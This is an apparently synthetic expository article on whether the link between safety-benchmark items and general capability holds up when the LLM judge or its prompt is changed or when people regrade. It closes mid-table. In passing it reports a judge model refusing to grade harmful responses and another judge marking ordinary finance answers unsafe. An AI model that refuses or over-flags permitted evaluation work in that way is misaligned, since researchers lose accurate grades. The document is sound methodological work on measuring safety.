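# Regrading safety benchmark items: does an item's link to general capability survive a change of judge or human grading?

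## What a capability loading is and where the judge enters it

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts, called items, with a rule for scoring the responses. Researchers use them to compare how language models behave when a request is dangerous, biased or misleading. They send every item to every model under test, store the responses and mark each one safe or harmful. Marking by hand is slow (1,000 items put to 50 models give 50,000 responses), so the marks usually come from a judge, which is a second language model, or a classifier trained for the job, working from instructions about what counts as harm. The judge configuration is the judge model plus the exact wording of its instructions.

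Some designers then drop items whose marks correlate with the general capability of the tested models, because they think such items measure ability rather than safety. But a judge assigns those marks, and another judge or a person might mark enough of the same responses differently to change which items are dropped. Regrading would test this directly by having another judge or people mark the same stored responses, then recomputing each item's correlation with capability. No published study appears to have done this, so the evidence has to come from related work on benchmark correlations, judges' errors and human grading.

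### From stored responses to a loading

The marks form a table with one row per model and one column per item. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers up to 192 models on eight benchmarks, but six models are enough to show the arithmetic. In this invented example, 1 is a safe mark and 0 is a harmful one.

| Model | Capability score | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
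| B | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second column holds the capability score, one number per model that summarises its results on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave a recipe for it. They ran 26 open chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, among them the multiple-choice exam MMLU and the school mathematics set GSM8K, and arranged the results in a matrix $B$ with a row for each model. They rescaled every column to mean 0 and variance 1. Principal component analysis then gave them the direction along which the models differ most, a list of 12 weights called the first principal component, $PC_1$. The capability score of model $m$ is the weighted sum of its results:

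$$c_m = (B \cdot PC_1)_m$$

For the chat models, this one direction accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the results. Scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, and they are meaningful only within this set of models.

A plain average would be simpler than a principal component. A reader raised this in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), a post by adamk, Ren and colleagues that summarises the work. In reply, adamk said that the principal component gives more weight to benchmarks that separate models better, but that averages would probably lead to much the same conclusions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, uses fewer tests, combining only MMLU and the graduate-level science test GPQA into a composite.

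An item's capability loading is the strength of the link between its column of marks and the column of capability scores. One form of it is a correlation across models,

$$r_j = \mathrm{corr}_m(x_{mj},\, c_m),$$

where $x_{mj}$ is the mark of model $m$ on item $j$. In the table item 1 has a loading of 0.93, because the three stronger models pass and the three weaker ones fail. Item 2 has a loading of 0. Item 3 has −0.82: the strongest two models are the ones that give a harmful answer.

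The other form is the slope $\beta_j$ in a logistic regression,

$$\log\frac{P(x_{mj}=1)}{P(x_{mj}=0)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j c_m .$$

Each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of a safe mark by $e^{\beta_j}$. The two forms can rank items differently because the maximum possible correlation with a 0/1 mark is lower when nearly every model passes, whereas the slope model accounts for the pass rate through $\alpha_j$. In a small table, the slope may have no finite estimate. On item 1, a single capability threshold perfectly separates the passing models from the failing ones, so the best-fitting slope is infinite and the analyst needs a penalty or a prior to get a finite one.

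### The screening cutoff

A screening cutoff is the size of loading above which the designer drops an item. With a cutoff of 0.5 on the correlation, the designer drops items 1 and 3 and keeps item 2.

The motive is to avoid what Ren and colleagues call safetywashing, presenting capability gains as safety gains. If scores on a safety benchmark rise with capability, a developer can raise them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues advised reporting the correlation with capability for every new safety benchmark and designing benchmarks where that correlation is low. Dropping high-loading items is one way to follow this advice, though they worked with whole benchmarks and set no cutoff for items.

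They did set a threshold for benchmarks, counting a correlation under 40% as low. For comparison, the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at 81.5%, and their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The 40% threshold doesn't carry over to single items, because one 0/1 mark is much noisier than a total over hundreds of them. Even if each item has only a modest loading, the benchmark's total score can follow capability closely when the loadings are all in the same direction.

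A high loading does not prove that an item is bad. Some safety properties may really improve as models get more capable. Ren and colleagues accept this but argue that researchers should then work on problems that scaling will not fix. We should also expect links in the opposite direction. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that the capability that makes a model a good chemistry tutor also makes it more useful for causing harm. A designer who is wary of dropping items can keep them all and control for capability afterwards. *Safety, or Just Capability?* does this with partial correlations, which hold the MMLU/GPQA composite constant. Across 20 models, that composite correlated at 0.60 with success on a set of retail tasks, and no safety score had a significant association with success once the composite was held constant.

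### Loading is not discrimination

Readers who know test theory may take the loading for item discrimination, a quantity from item response theory. That theory models each mark as the outcome of a trait of the model and some properties of the item. In its two-parameter form,

$$P(x_{mj}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)}},$$

Here $b_j$ is the item's difficulty and $a_j$ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates models just below $b_j$ on the trait from models just above it. The equation has the same form as the logistic regression for the loading, but its predictor is the trait $\theta_m$, which comes from the safety marks themselves, rather than $c_m$, which comes from other tests.

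An item's discrimination alone therefore doesn't show whether the item is linked to capability. Suppose a benchmark consists of plainly worded dangerous requests, and the models vary a good deal in how readily they refuse, for reasons unrelated to capability. A typical item will have high discrimination and a capability loading near zero. Now add one item that puts the same kind of request in a cipher. Weak models cannot decode it and produce harmless nonsense, while strong models decode it and some of them comply. The new item can have a strongly negative capability loading and hardly any discrimination on the refusal trait. If the refusal trait follows capability across the tested models, the two quantities will mostly agree, but researchers have to check this for each benchmark and set of models.

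The distinction matters because most item-level tools use only the benchmark's own scores. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses discrimination to choose a short list of informative items, and *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes an audit that flags suspect items by their correlations with other items and with the total score. A benchmark that measured only capability could easily pass such an audit, since its items would correlate with one another.

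### What whole benchmarks show

The practice began with the 2024 results, which are now dated because they came from the open chat models of that time, such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5. For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues oriented the scores so that higher meant safer, then computed the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between those scores and the capability scores. adamk and colleagues put the share of benchmarks with a high correlation at around half. The correlation was 81.2% for the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 82.2% for the moral-judgement set ETHICS. The correlations for three sets of jailbreaks, prompts meant to break a model's safeguards, were between −28% and −43%. The correlation for a test of hazardous biology knowledge was −87.5%, because knowing more counts as less safe on that test.

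A benchmark's overall correlation with capability can hide opposite correlations among its items. In BBQ, a test of social bias, the passage leaves the answer open for some questions and settles it for others. The open questions correlated with capability at −37.3% and the settled ones at 76.8%. This difference is a fair argument for looking at individual items.

Two more of their results bear directly on grading. When models answered TruthfulQA in their own words, a GPT-4o judge marked the answers. The chat models' scores correlated with capability at 32.8% for truth alone, below the 40% line, and at 72.9% for truth and informativeness together. For base models, which have had no chat training, the correlation was higher for truth alone (74.7%) than for the combined score (49.6%). Changing what counts as a good answer, with the same judge, was enough to move the benchmark across the 40%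 line for chat models.

The other result concerns HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. On direct requests without a jailbreak, the correlation was −18.2% for chat models and −65.5% for base models, probably partly because weak base models write text too garbled to count as help. A judge's instructions determine whether a garbled attempt counts as harmful, so the size of such a correlation may depend on them.

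The choice of models also matters. Commenting on the post by adamk and colleagues, shash42 objected that newer models are both more capable and more heavily trained for safety, so the correlations could reflect how the field has developed rather than anything about the benchmarks. shash42 added that a careful selection of models could lower a correlation. adamk agreed that the figures depend on the models and the capability tests, but defended them as a practical starting point.

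Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, that included an item-level analysis. They collected responses from 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them safety benchmarks. They excluded four benchmarks on which the top models barely differed from the median model and four whose scores depended on output format, leaving 48 for the correlations. Of these, 37 had 0/1 marks and could be included in the item-level analysis.

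On total scores, they found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts. The difference in absolute correlation was small, averaging 0.04 across the four concepts.

For the item-level analysis, they fitted two versions of a one-parameter item response model to pairs of benchmarks. One version gave each tested model a single trait for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate trait for each. They held out 20% of the marks and measured how well each version predicted them using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen fail. If separate traits barely raise AUC, one shared trait describes the pair about as well. The average gain was 0.012 among capability benchmarks and the same between ethics and capability benchmarks,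 so the ethics benchmarks look much like capability tests at the item level too. The gain was 0.062 between benchmarks of refusal and those of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

Mostly the two analyses agreed. In three pairs they did not:

| Safety benchmark | Capability benchmark | Correlation of total scores | AUC gain from separate traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM (bias) | EntityMatching | 0.57 | 0.063 |
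| SG-Bench, multiple choice (refusal) | Synthetic reasoning | 0.51 | 0.035 |
| SG-Bench, multiple choice (refusal) | LSAT | 0.50 | 0.030 |

The total scores in these pairs are correlated, but separate traits predict the individual marks noticeably better than a single shared trait does. Desai and colleagues treat neither analysis as decisive. For screening, this means that a benchmark's correlation with capability is a poor guide to which of its items account for that correlation, or whether any small group of them does.

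Their analysis does not provide the loadings, though. Their one-parameter model gives every item the same discrimination and lets only difficulty vary, and they compare benchmarks with each other rather than single items with an outside capability score. They also say that their tests of whether benchmarks measure distinct concepts do not account for a dominant general ability behind many of the scores. They released the outputs and scores for every item, so another researcher could compute loadings from them.

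The study also contains the closest thing to the missing experiment. The researchers used the language model Qwen3-30B to grade several benchmarks that had no available judge of their own. They then regraded four of these, XSTest, SGXSTest, OR-Bench and XSafety, with Llama-3.3-70B and recomputed nine summary statistics. All nine conclusions held, and no statistic moved by more than 0.06. For instance, the correlation between refusal and over-refusal went from −0.42 to −0.48. This is reassuring about the overall findings but weak evidence about individual items, because many grades can change in both directions while the ranking of 53 models stays the same, and several of the nine statistics involved none of the regraded benchmarks.

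Another of their findings, by contrast, is consistent with a large judge effect, but the design cannot isolate one. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks were more likely to rank models alike if both used free responses marked by a language model (a coefficient of 0.526), while sharing a concept did not predict this (−0.058). Nearly all the refusal benchmarks had a judge and none of the reasoning benchmarks did, so judging, free-text answers and refusal tend to occur together.

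### How the judge's errors reach the loading

To follow an error from the judge to the loading one needs two rates. Sensitivity ($Se$) is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge marks harmful. Specificity ($Sp$) is the share of truly safe responses that it marks safe. If a fraction $s$ of the responses at some level of capability is truly safe, the fraction that gets a safe mark is

$$(1-Se) + (Se+Sp-1)\,s .$$

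If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 for all models, and the truly safe share rises from 50% among weak models to 90% among strong ones, the share it marks safe rises from 55% to 83%, which is 28 points instead of 40. A judge with equal error rates across models therefore makes loadings look smaller than they are, and the designer keeps items that should have been removed. Capability-dependent error, where the error rates change with the capability of the model being graded, is more troublesome because it can create a loading on an item that has none.

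Both rates require known correct grades, and in practice human marks serve as those grades. Using the consensus of several judges instead is risky because judges share training data and conventions, so their errors coincide. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) warns that this can inflate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

When neither grader has a claim to be the truth, the common measure is Cohen's kappa,

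$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share that the two graders' overall rates would produce by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Suppose a judge and a person each mark 10 of 100 responses harmful, and only 5 of these are the same. They agree on 90% of the responses, which sounds good. Chance alone would give 82%, so kappa is 0.44. With the person's marks as the standard, the judge's specificity is 94% but its sensitivity is 50%, and it has missed half the harm.

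None of these figures, taken over all models together, determines how a loading changes, because the change depends on which models the judges disagree about. Item 1 in the table has a loading of 0.93. One new judge agrees with every mark except that of model F, the strongest, whose response it marks harmful. The loading drops to 0.49, just under the cutoff of 0.5, so the item is kept. A second new judge differs only on model D, which gives a loading of 0.82, so the item is removed. Yet both new judges agree with the old one on five marks out of six, and both have a kappa of 0.67. Using only six models exaggerates the effect of one mark, but the same thing can happen with more models when the disagreements are concentrated at one end of the capability scale.

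People disagree about how much checking a designer should do before dropping items. Some would rely on a single judge if its marks match human labels on a validation set. Others would regrade the stored responses with several judges and trust only the decisions that hold under all of them. A more demanding approach is to have people mark a subset of the stored responses and use their marks to correct the loadings. Still others doubt that human marks are a sound standard, and would estimate the errors of people and judges together in one statistical model.

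## The case for relying on one judge checked against human labels

Many safety benchmarks depend on a single judge. The designers choose a judge configuration, have people mark a sample of the stored responses, report how well the two sets of marks agree, and use the judge's marks for everything else. A designer who screens items by capability loading can do the same. The argument for stopping there is that marking the full table by hand is impractical, the judge agrees well with people on the sample, and its remaining errors should make existing loadings smaller without creating new ones.

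### Why the full table needs a judge

Estimating an item's loading on general capability takes more grading than estimating a benchmark average. A designer can estimate the overall share of harmful responses by grading a few hundred responses chosen at random. A loading requires grades for many models on the same item, and screening requires a loading for every item, so a small random sample is not enough. Each newly released model adds one more response per item. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe judges as a low-cost and scalable alternative to human evaluation, and the saving is greatest when so many responses need grading.

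*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) illustrates how much work human grading takes. Ten models answered 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages, producing 60,000 responses. Eighteen bilingual annotators labeled 3,000 of them, or about 167 each if no response went to two people. Labeling all 60,000 would have meant more than 3,300 each.

Researchers have checked judges against people since at least 2024. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench (a set of requests that a model should refuse) each fine-tuned a smaller open model as a judge and compared its grades with human labels. Those validations are now out of date because they covered the judges and tested models of that time.

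Checking that a judge's marks are consistent with one another does not remove the need for human labels, as Zhu (2026) found in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists, using answers built so that the correct verdicts were known. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, although the judge got 4.72% of verdicts wrong. In simulations with the error rate held at that level, changing how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68, so it depends heavily on what the judge is marking.

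### How well judges match people

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri used a GPT-4o judge to label each response safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. Human annotators labelled a 5% sample balanced across harm categories, languages and models, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. Average kappa was 0.64 between the judge and the humans, and 0.67 among the annotators. On this measure, the judge agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other, which is good support for using it. By category, kappa ranged from 0.56 for deliberately tricky prompts to 0.71 for harmful instructions.

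These figures are an imperfect guide for a designer estimating a loading. Disagreements between the "safe answer" and "refusal" labels lower kappa but wouldn't affect the loading, because both labels would count as safe. The instructions also differed slightly, since the annotators had a rule to label a response unsafe if it felt 60/40 unsafe and the judge's prompt did not include it.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also counted the judge's errors in a sample of 400 responses. The judge had labelled 33 unsafe responses safe and 15 harmless ones unsafe, so these two kinds of error affected 12% of the sample. Because most responses were harmless, that figure understates how often the judge missed unsafe ones. If the judge labelled the same share of this sample unsafe as of the whole benchmark (18.7%), its sensitivity was only about 64% and its specificity about 95%. This rough estimate suggests that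 the judge missed about a third of the unsafe responses.

*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) reports closer agreement. The researchers rewrote harmful requests with persuasive tactics such as appeals to authority, translated them into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, and sent the 7,200 prompts to five open models. A Gemini-2.5-Flash judge scored each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). For each language, two native speakers independently scored 100 responses under the same policy and scoring rules, without seeing the models' names. When the researchers reduced the scores to safe or unsafe, kappa was 0.81 for Marathi and 0.84 for Hindi. The paper gives 0.84 for Bengali in its text but 0.89 in a table, which also lists 1.00 for Punjabi.

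Even so, the attack success rate was 4 to 8 percentage points higher under the judge than under human grading in all four languages. Punjabi had a gap of 4 points despite perfect agreement on kappa, probably because the two figures use different thresholds. Kappa treats a score of 3 or more as unsafe, whereas an attack counts as successful only at 4 or more. A judge can match people exactly at one threshold and differ from them at another, so a validation figure applies only to the threshold used to calculate it.

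The third check comes from *XL-SafetyBench*, for which Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,500 jailbreak prompts around local crimes, laws and platforms in ten countries. GPT-5.2 judged the responses. In each of seven countries, one native speaker marked 100 responses safe or unsafe, and these 700 marks agreed with the judge's 82.9% of the time (kappa 0.66). Because each country had only one annotator, some of the disagreement may come from that person's own habits.

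Researchers usually call results like these three substantial agreement or better. They apply to responses like those in the samples and may not carry over to responses from new kinds of attack.

### Random flips and model rankings

Choi and colleagues then tested whether the remaining errors could have changed their findings. They ran 1,000 simulations in which they flipped marks at random, at rates based on the observed disagreement between the judge and human labels. They also tried higher rates, including a setting that doubled the assumed rates in five countries. The mean rank correlation between the original and perturbed model rankings ranged from 0.933 to 0.975 across the settings.

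A correlation across models also survived the random flips. Among 27 models built for particular countries, those with low attack success tended to give many irrelevant or incoherent replies, with a correlation of −0.81. After the flips, the correlation averaged −0.806 and stayed below −0.766 in every run. This is fair evidence for relying on one judge, since a capability loading is also a correlation across models.

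But the correlation that held up under random flips was between averages. Each of the 27 models had up to 450 jailbreak responses, and random flips largely cancel over that many. A single item in this benchmark has at most 13 marks, from the ten leading international models and the three local models for its country. At a flip rate of 17%, about two of the 13 would change. The ranking was also easy to preserve because attack success ranged from 2.8% to 98.8% among the international models. Choi and colleagues caution that the simulations support robustness to random errors but do not rule out systematic bias.

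### What random error does to a loading

The earlier formula for the share of responses that a judge marks safe also gives the exact effect on a loading. Let $t_{mj}$ be 1 if the response of model $m$ to item $j$ is truly safe and 0 if it is harmful. For a single response, the expected value of the judge's mark $x_{mj}$ is then

$$E[x_{mj} \mid t_{mj}] = (1-Se) + J\,t_{mj}, \qquad J = Se + Sp - 1 .$$

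$J$ is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose marks are unrelated to the truth. Lee and colleagues use the same relation, written for correct and incorrect answers, to show how a judge's errors bias reported accuracy.

Now suppose that the two error rates are the same at every level of capability. The constant $1-Se$ raises the safe rate of all models alike, so it adds nothing to the covariance with the capability score $c_m$. Only the second term contributes:

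$$\mathrm{cov}_m(x_{mj},\,c_m) = J\,\mathrm{cov}_m(t_{mj},\,c_m).$$

The case for using one judge relies on attenuation. If an item's true covariance with general capability is nonzero, the expected covariance from the judge's marks has the same sign but a smaller magnitude, provided the judge does better than chance. If the true covariance is zero, the expected covariance is also zero.

In a hypothetical example, half the tested models are weak and half are strong, with capability scores of −1 and +1. On one item, the weak models give a truly safe response 60% of the time and the strong ones 90%. The covariance between capability and the true marks is half the difference between these rates, or 0.15. Overall, 75% of responses are safe, so the standard deviation of the true marks is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} = 0.433$. The true loading is therefore $0.15/0.433$, or about 0.35.

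The judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, so $J$ is 0.80. It marks 63% of the weak models' responses safe ($0.15 + 0.80 \times 0.60$) and 87% of the strong models' responses. The covariance falls to 0.12. The overall safe rate happens to stay at 75%, so the standard deviation doesn't change. The loading drops to about 0.28, which is below the screening cutoff of 0.30, so the designer keeps an item that should be removed.

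The loading also falls when it is measured by a logistic slope instead of a correlation. The difference in log-odds between strong and weak models drops from 1.79 to 1.37, a slightly larger percentage drop than the correlation's.

If an item has no true link to capability, random judge errors leave its expected loading at zero. For example, if 90% of responses are truly safe in both groups, the judge marks 87% safe in both. With few models, these errors can still produce a sizeable loading by chance, in either direction.

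A screening that errs towards keeping items is acceptable to a designer who fears losing good safety items. It is a problem for one who wants the final benchmark to be unrelated to general capability, though a lower cutoff would help. In the example, a cutoff of 0.24 on the judged loading is equivalent to one of 0.30 on the true loading.

All of this assumes that the judge has no capability-dependent error.

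### The same judge weakens some items more than others

Lowering the cutoff works if the judge shrinks every loading by the same factor. It doesn't, even when its errors have nothing to do with capability. For the correlation form of the loading, the full relation is

$$r^{\text{judged}}_j = J_j \,\frac{\sigma_{t,j}}{\sigma_{x,j}}\; r^{\text{true}}_j ,$$

where $\sigma_{t,j}$ and $\sigma_{x,j}$ are the standard deviations of the true and judged marks on item $j$. Both $J_j$ and the ratio of standard deviations can vary from item to item. The table below starts with the example just worked, as item 4, and adds three more invented items.

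| Item | True safe rate, weak / strong models | Sensitivity | Specificity | True loading | Judged loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% / 90% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 76% / 100% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 60% / 90% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 50% / 90% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

The judge has the same error rates on items 4 and 5, yet the order of their loadings reverses. Harmful responses are rarer on item 5, so the judge's false alarms add more to the variation in its marks and lower its loading more.

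Items 6 and 7 differ in how easy the harm is to spot. Item 6 could be a blunt request for weapon instructions, where compliance is obvious. Item 7 could ask for health advice, where the harm might lie in one false sentence that the judge misses 40% of the time. With a cutoff of 0.30 on the judged loadings, the designer drops item 6 and keeps item 7, although item 7 has the stronger link to capability. No single cutoff fixes this, because the judged loadings rank the two items in the wrong order.

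If these two items made up the benchmark, the judge would agree with the truth on about 90% of responses. That figure would look better in a validation report than Choi and colleagues' 82.9%, but the report would not identify item 7 as a problem.

Real judges' errors do seem to cluster. In the science-answer study, Zhu found that five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. Each line had about 14 verdicts, so the judge was wrong roughly 36% of the time on those five lines and about 3.5% of the time on the rest. Safety items may behave differently from science checklists, but the range of kappas that Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report across harm categories also suggests that some prompts are harder to judge than others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise identifies uneven judge performance across an evaluation set as a cause of biased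 or unstable results.

Zhu recommends reporting false-accept and false-reject rates for each checklist line. The equivalent here would be a sensitivity and a specificity for each item, and the usual validation samples are far too thin for that:

| Study | Items | Human-marked responses | Human-marked responses per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | 6,000 | 3,000 | 0.5 |
| Mondal and colleagues | 7,200 | 400 | 0.06 |
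| Choi and colleagues, jailbreaks | 4,500 | 700 | 0.16 |

These samples were meant to check a judge overall, and they are reasonable for that. Using human marks to estimate the judge's error rates on each item is expensive. Suppose 50 models answer an item and ten of the responses are harmful. Even if people mark all 50, the estimate of sensitivity rests on ten responses, and for a judge with a true sensitivity of 0.85 it could easily fall anywhere between 0.6 and 1. With all 50 responses marked, the designer can also compute the item's loading directly from the human marks, without the judge.

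## The case for regrading with several judges

Human grading of every item is expensive, but running another judge over the stored responses takes only computing time. Some researchers therefore vary the judge configuration and look at how much their results change. By the same reasoning, a designer screening items should report a capability loading only if it holds across reasonable judge configurations. An item with a loading of 0.6 under one judge and 0.2 under another may or may not follow capability, and the designer shouldn't drop it based on the first loading alone.

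The best evidence for this view is Zhang's (2026) finding, in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, that rewording a judge's instructions could change a model's harmful-response rate by more than 20 percentage points. Zhang suggests that benchmarks report the range of results across several wordings, but offers this as an observation rather than a validated protocol. The procedure below extends the suggestion to loadings, which nobody appears to have done.

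### The procedure

1. Freeze the responses. Each model answers each item once, and all judges grade the same stored text.
2. Fix one written definition of harm, which every configuration shares.
3. Choose judges from different developers, preferably none of them among the tested models.
4. Have every judge grade every response under several wordings of the instructions.
5. For each item, compute the agreement between configurations and the loading under each one.
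6. Report the range of each item's loading, and the share of items whose loading is above the screening cutoff under some configurations and below it under others.

The shared definition matters because judges can disagree about policy as well as facts. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same prompt asking whether responses were safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most answers about regulated fields such as finance unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges mostly marked them safe. A definition that settled whether such advice is safe would probably have removed much of the disagreement.

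Some judges also fail to grade some of the responses. When Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, tested possible judges on one model's answers to HarmBench, GPT-4o graded all of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 72.8%. Claude tended to refuse when the responses were more harmful, so discarding the missing verdicts removes evidence against the least safe models. These judges are now old, but newer ones could have the same problem. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, note that discarding missing verdicts, counting them as one of the two labels and keeping them as a third label answer different questions. A designer should therefore report how missing verdicts were handled and what share of responses each judge graded.

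The next table gives invented loadings for three items under three judges (A, B and C) and two wordings, with a cutoff of 0.5.

| Item | A, wording 1 | A, wording 2 | B, wording 1 | B, wording 2 | C, wording 1 | C, wording 2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.57 | Drop |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.47 | Unsettled |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.08 | Keep |

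One item in three crosses the cutoff. Item 10 has the widest range, but every configuration leads to the same decision. Item 9's range is less than half as wide, yet all three judges put it above the cutoff with wording 1 and below it with wording 2. If the designer had used only judge A with wording 1 and judge B with wording 2, this change would have looked like a disagreement between judges, so every judge needs to grade under every wording.

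Adding configurations can widen an item's range of loadings but never narrow it, so the share of unsettled items is comparable only between benchmarks graded with similar sets of configurations. The designer also needs to define "reasonable", because one careless prompt can make any item look fragile. The designer can guard against this by listing the configurations before computing any loadings and requiring each to pass a basic check against human labels. With few models, some changes in loading will come from chance, which paired resampling can help to assess.

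The computing bill is considerable but manageable. Three judges with three wordings each would produce 450,000 marks for 1,000 items and 50 models.

### What wording alone can do

Zhang collected one response from each of six models to each of the 400 behaviours in HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the responses under 12 prompts. Half the prompts told it to break a response into claims and assess each one, and half asked for a single overall judgement. Within each half, some prompts gave the judge an expert persona and some used neutral language. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations. All 12 prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour.

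DeepSeek V3 had a harmful rate of 13.3% under one judge prompt and 37.5% under another, a swing of 24.2 points (95% interval 20.4 to 28.7). The swing averaged 13.4 points across the six models. Most of it came from wording differences that look trivial. For example, one version called the judge a "senior AI safety evaluator" and another a "seasoned content safety specialist". Among prompts with the same structure and framing, the swing still averaged 10.8 points and reached 20.1 for DeepSeek. For five of the six models, the third version of each prompt gave the highest harmful rate in all four combinations of structure and framing.

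Extra strictness would have little effect on loadings if it affected all models equally, but Zhang's prompts affected the models very unevenly. The table compares the prompts with the lowest and highest average harmful rates.

| Tested model | Most lenient prompt | Strictest prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.8% | 17.0 |
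| GLM-5 | 8.3% | 23.0% | 14.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.5% | 13.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0 |

Switching prompts would change the loadings if the models with the large changes were mostly at one end of the capability scale, but many loadings could stay about the same if those models were spread evenly along it. Zhang did not compute capability scores or loadings, and six models would be too few to estimate loadings well.

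The swings also differed by topic. Across the 12 prompts, the harmful rate moved by 39.6 points on the 100 copyright items, 5.4 points on misinformation, the next largest swing, and 4.3 points on chemical and biological items. Zhang attributes the copyright result to responses whose harmfulness is open to interpretation, such as paraphrases of protected text. Copyright items make up a quarter of the benchmark, so they alone could shift the overall rate by about 10 points. This estimate is rough because the category averages imply an overall harmful rate of 9.4%, while the results by model give 12.2%.

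Verdicts on harassment items did not vary across prompts, because the judge marked no response harmful under any of them. An item that every model passes has no loading to estimate, so this result is poor evidence that judges handle harassment consistently.

The judge's wording may matter for only a recognisable minority of items, which a benchmark designer could find by regrading. The designer still has to check each item's loading, because changes in individual items can cancel out in a category average.

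Agreement between prompts was fair, with Cohen's kappa averaging 0.62 across the 66 pairs of prompts. Zhang also compared the model rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.89, so the rankings from two prompts typically differed in the order of one of the 15 pairs of models. DeepSeek was the least safe model under every prompt, and most reversals involved models with similar rates.

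### Changing the judge model as well

In a supplementary run, Zhang divided the 12 prompts among three judges. Sonnet used the first two versions of the claim-by-claim prompts, MiniMax M2 used the first two versions of the overall-judgement prompts, and GLM-5 used all the third versions. Average kappa fell to 0.47. Average tau fell to 0.74, which is equivalent to about two reversed pairs out of 15.

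This drop can't be attributed to the judge models alone, because every change of judge in this run was also a change of prompt. GLM-5 marked 14.2% of responses harmful, compared with 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax, but it was given prompts that also made Sonnet strict. Zhang's published rates for Sonnet on those prompts average 17.0%, which suggests that GLM-5 was the more lenient of the two. On MiniMax's prompts, Sonnet's published rates average 11.6%, compared with MiniMax's 8.6%. With prompts matched, both judges seem to have been about three points more lenient than Sonnet, a much smaller difference than the prompt wording produced.

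This comparison covers only average rates, and judges with similar averages can still disagree about individual responses. Zhang had no human labels either, so the study shows that configurations disagree but not which are more accurate. Zhang concludes that the benchmark is under-specified rather than inaccurate.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared judges more directly in *SHALLOWDEFEND*. They trained models to resist attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns, and six judges marked the same 3,738 dialogues from one of these models, a version of Qwen3-8B. For each pair of judges, the researchers computed the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two columns of 0/1 marks. The correlations were all positive but only moderate, and even judges of the same type disagreed on many dialogues. Because one model produced all the responses, these correlations don't show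 whether the disagreements depend on the model's capability.

Ma and colleagues also scored several models under each of the six judges. The table gives the percentage of safe responses on CoSafe, a set of multi-turn dialogues, before and after they trained Qwen3-8B with their method. The last column gives the corresponding gain on MultiBreak, another multi-turn set.

| Judge | CoSafe, original model | CoSafe, defended model | CoSafe gain in points | MultiBreak gain in points |
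|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82.6% | 99.3% | 16.7 | 73.8 |
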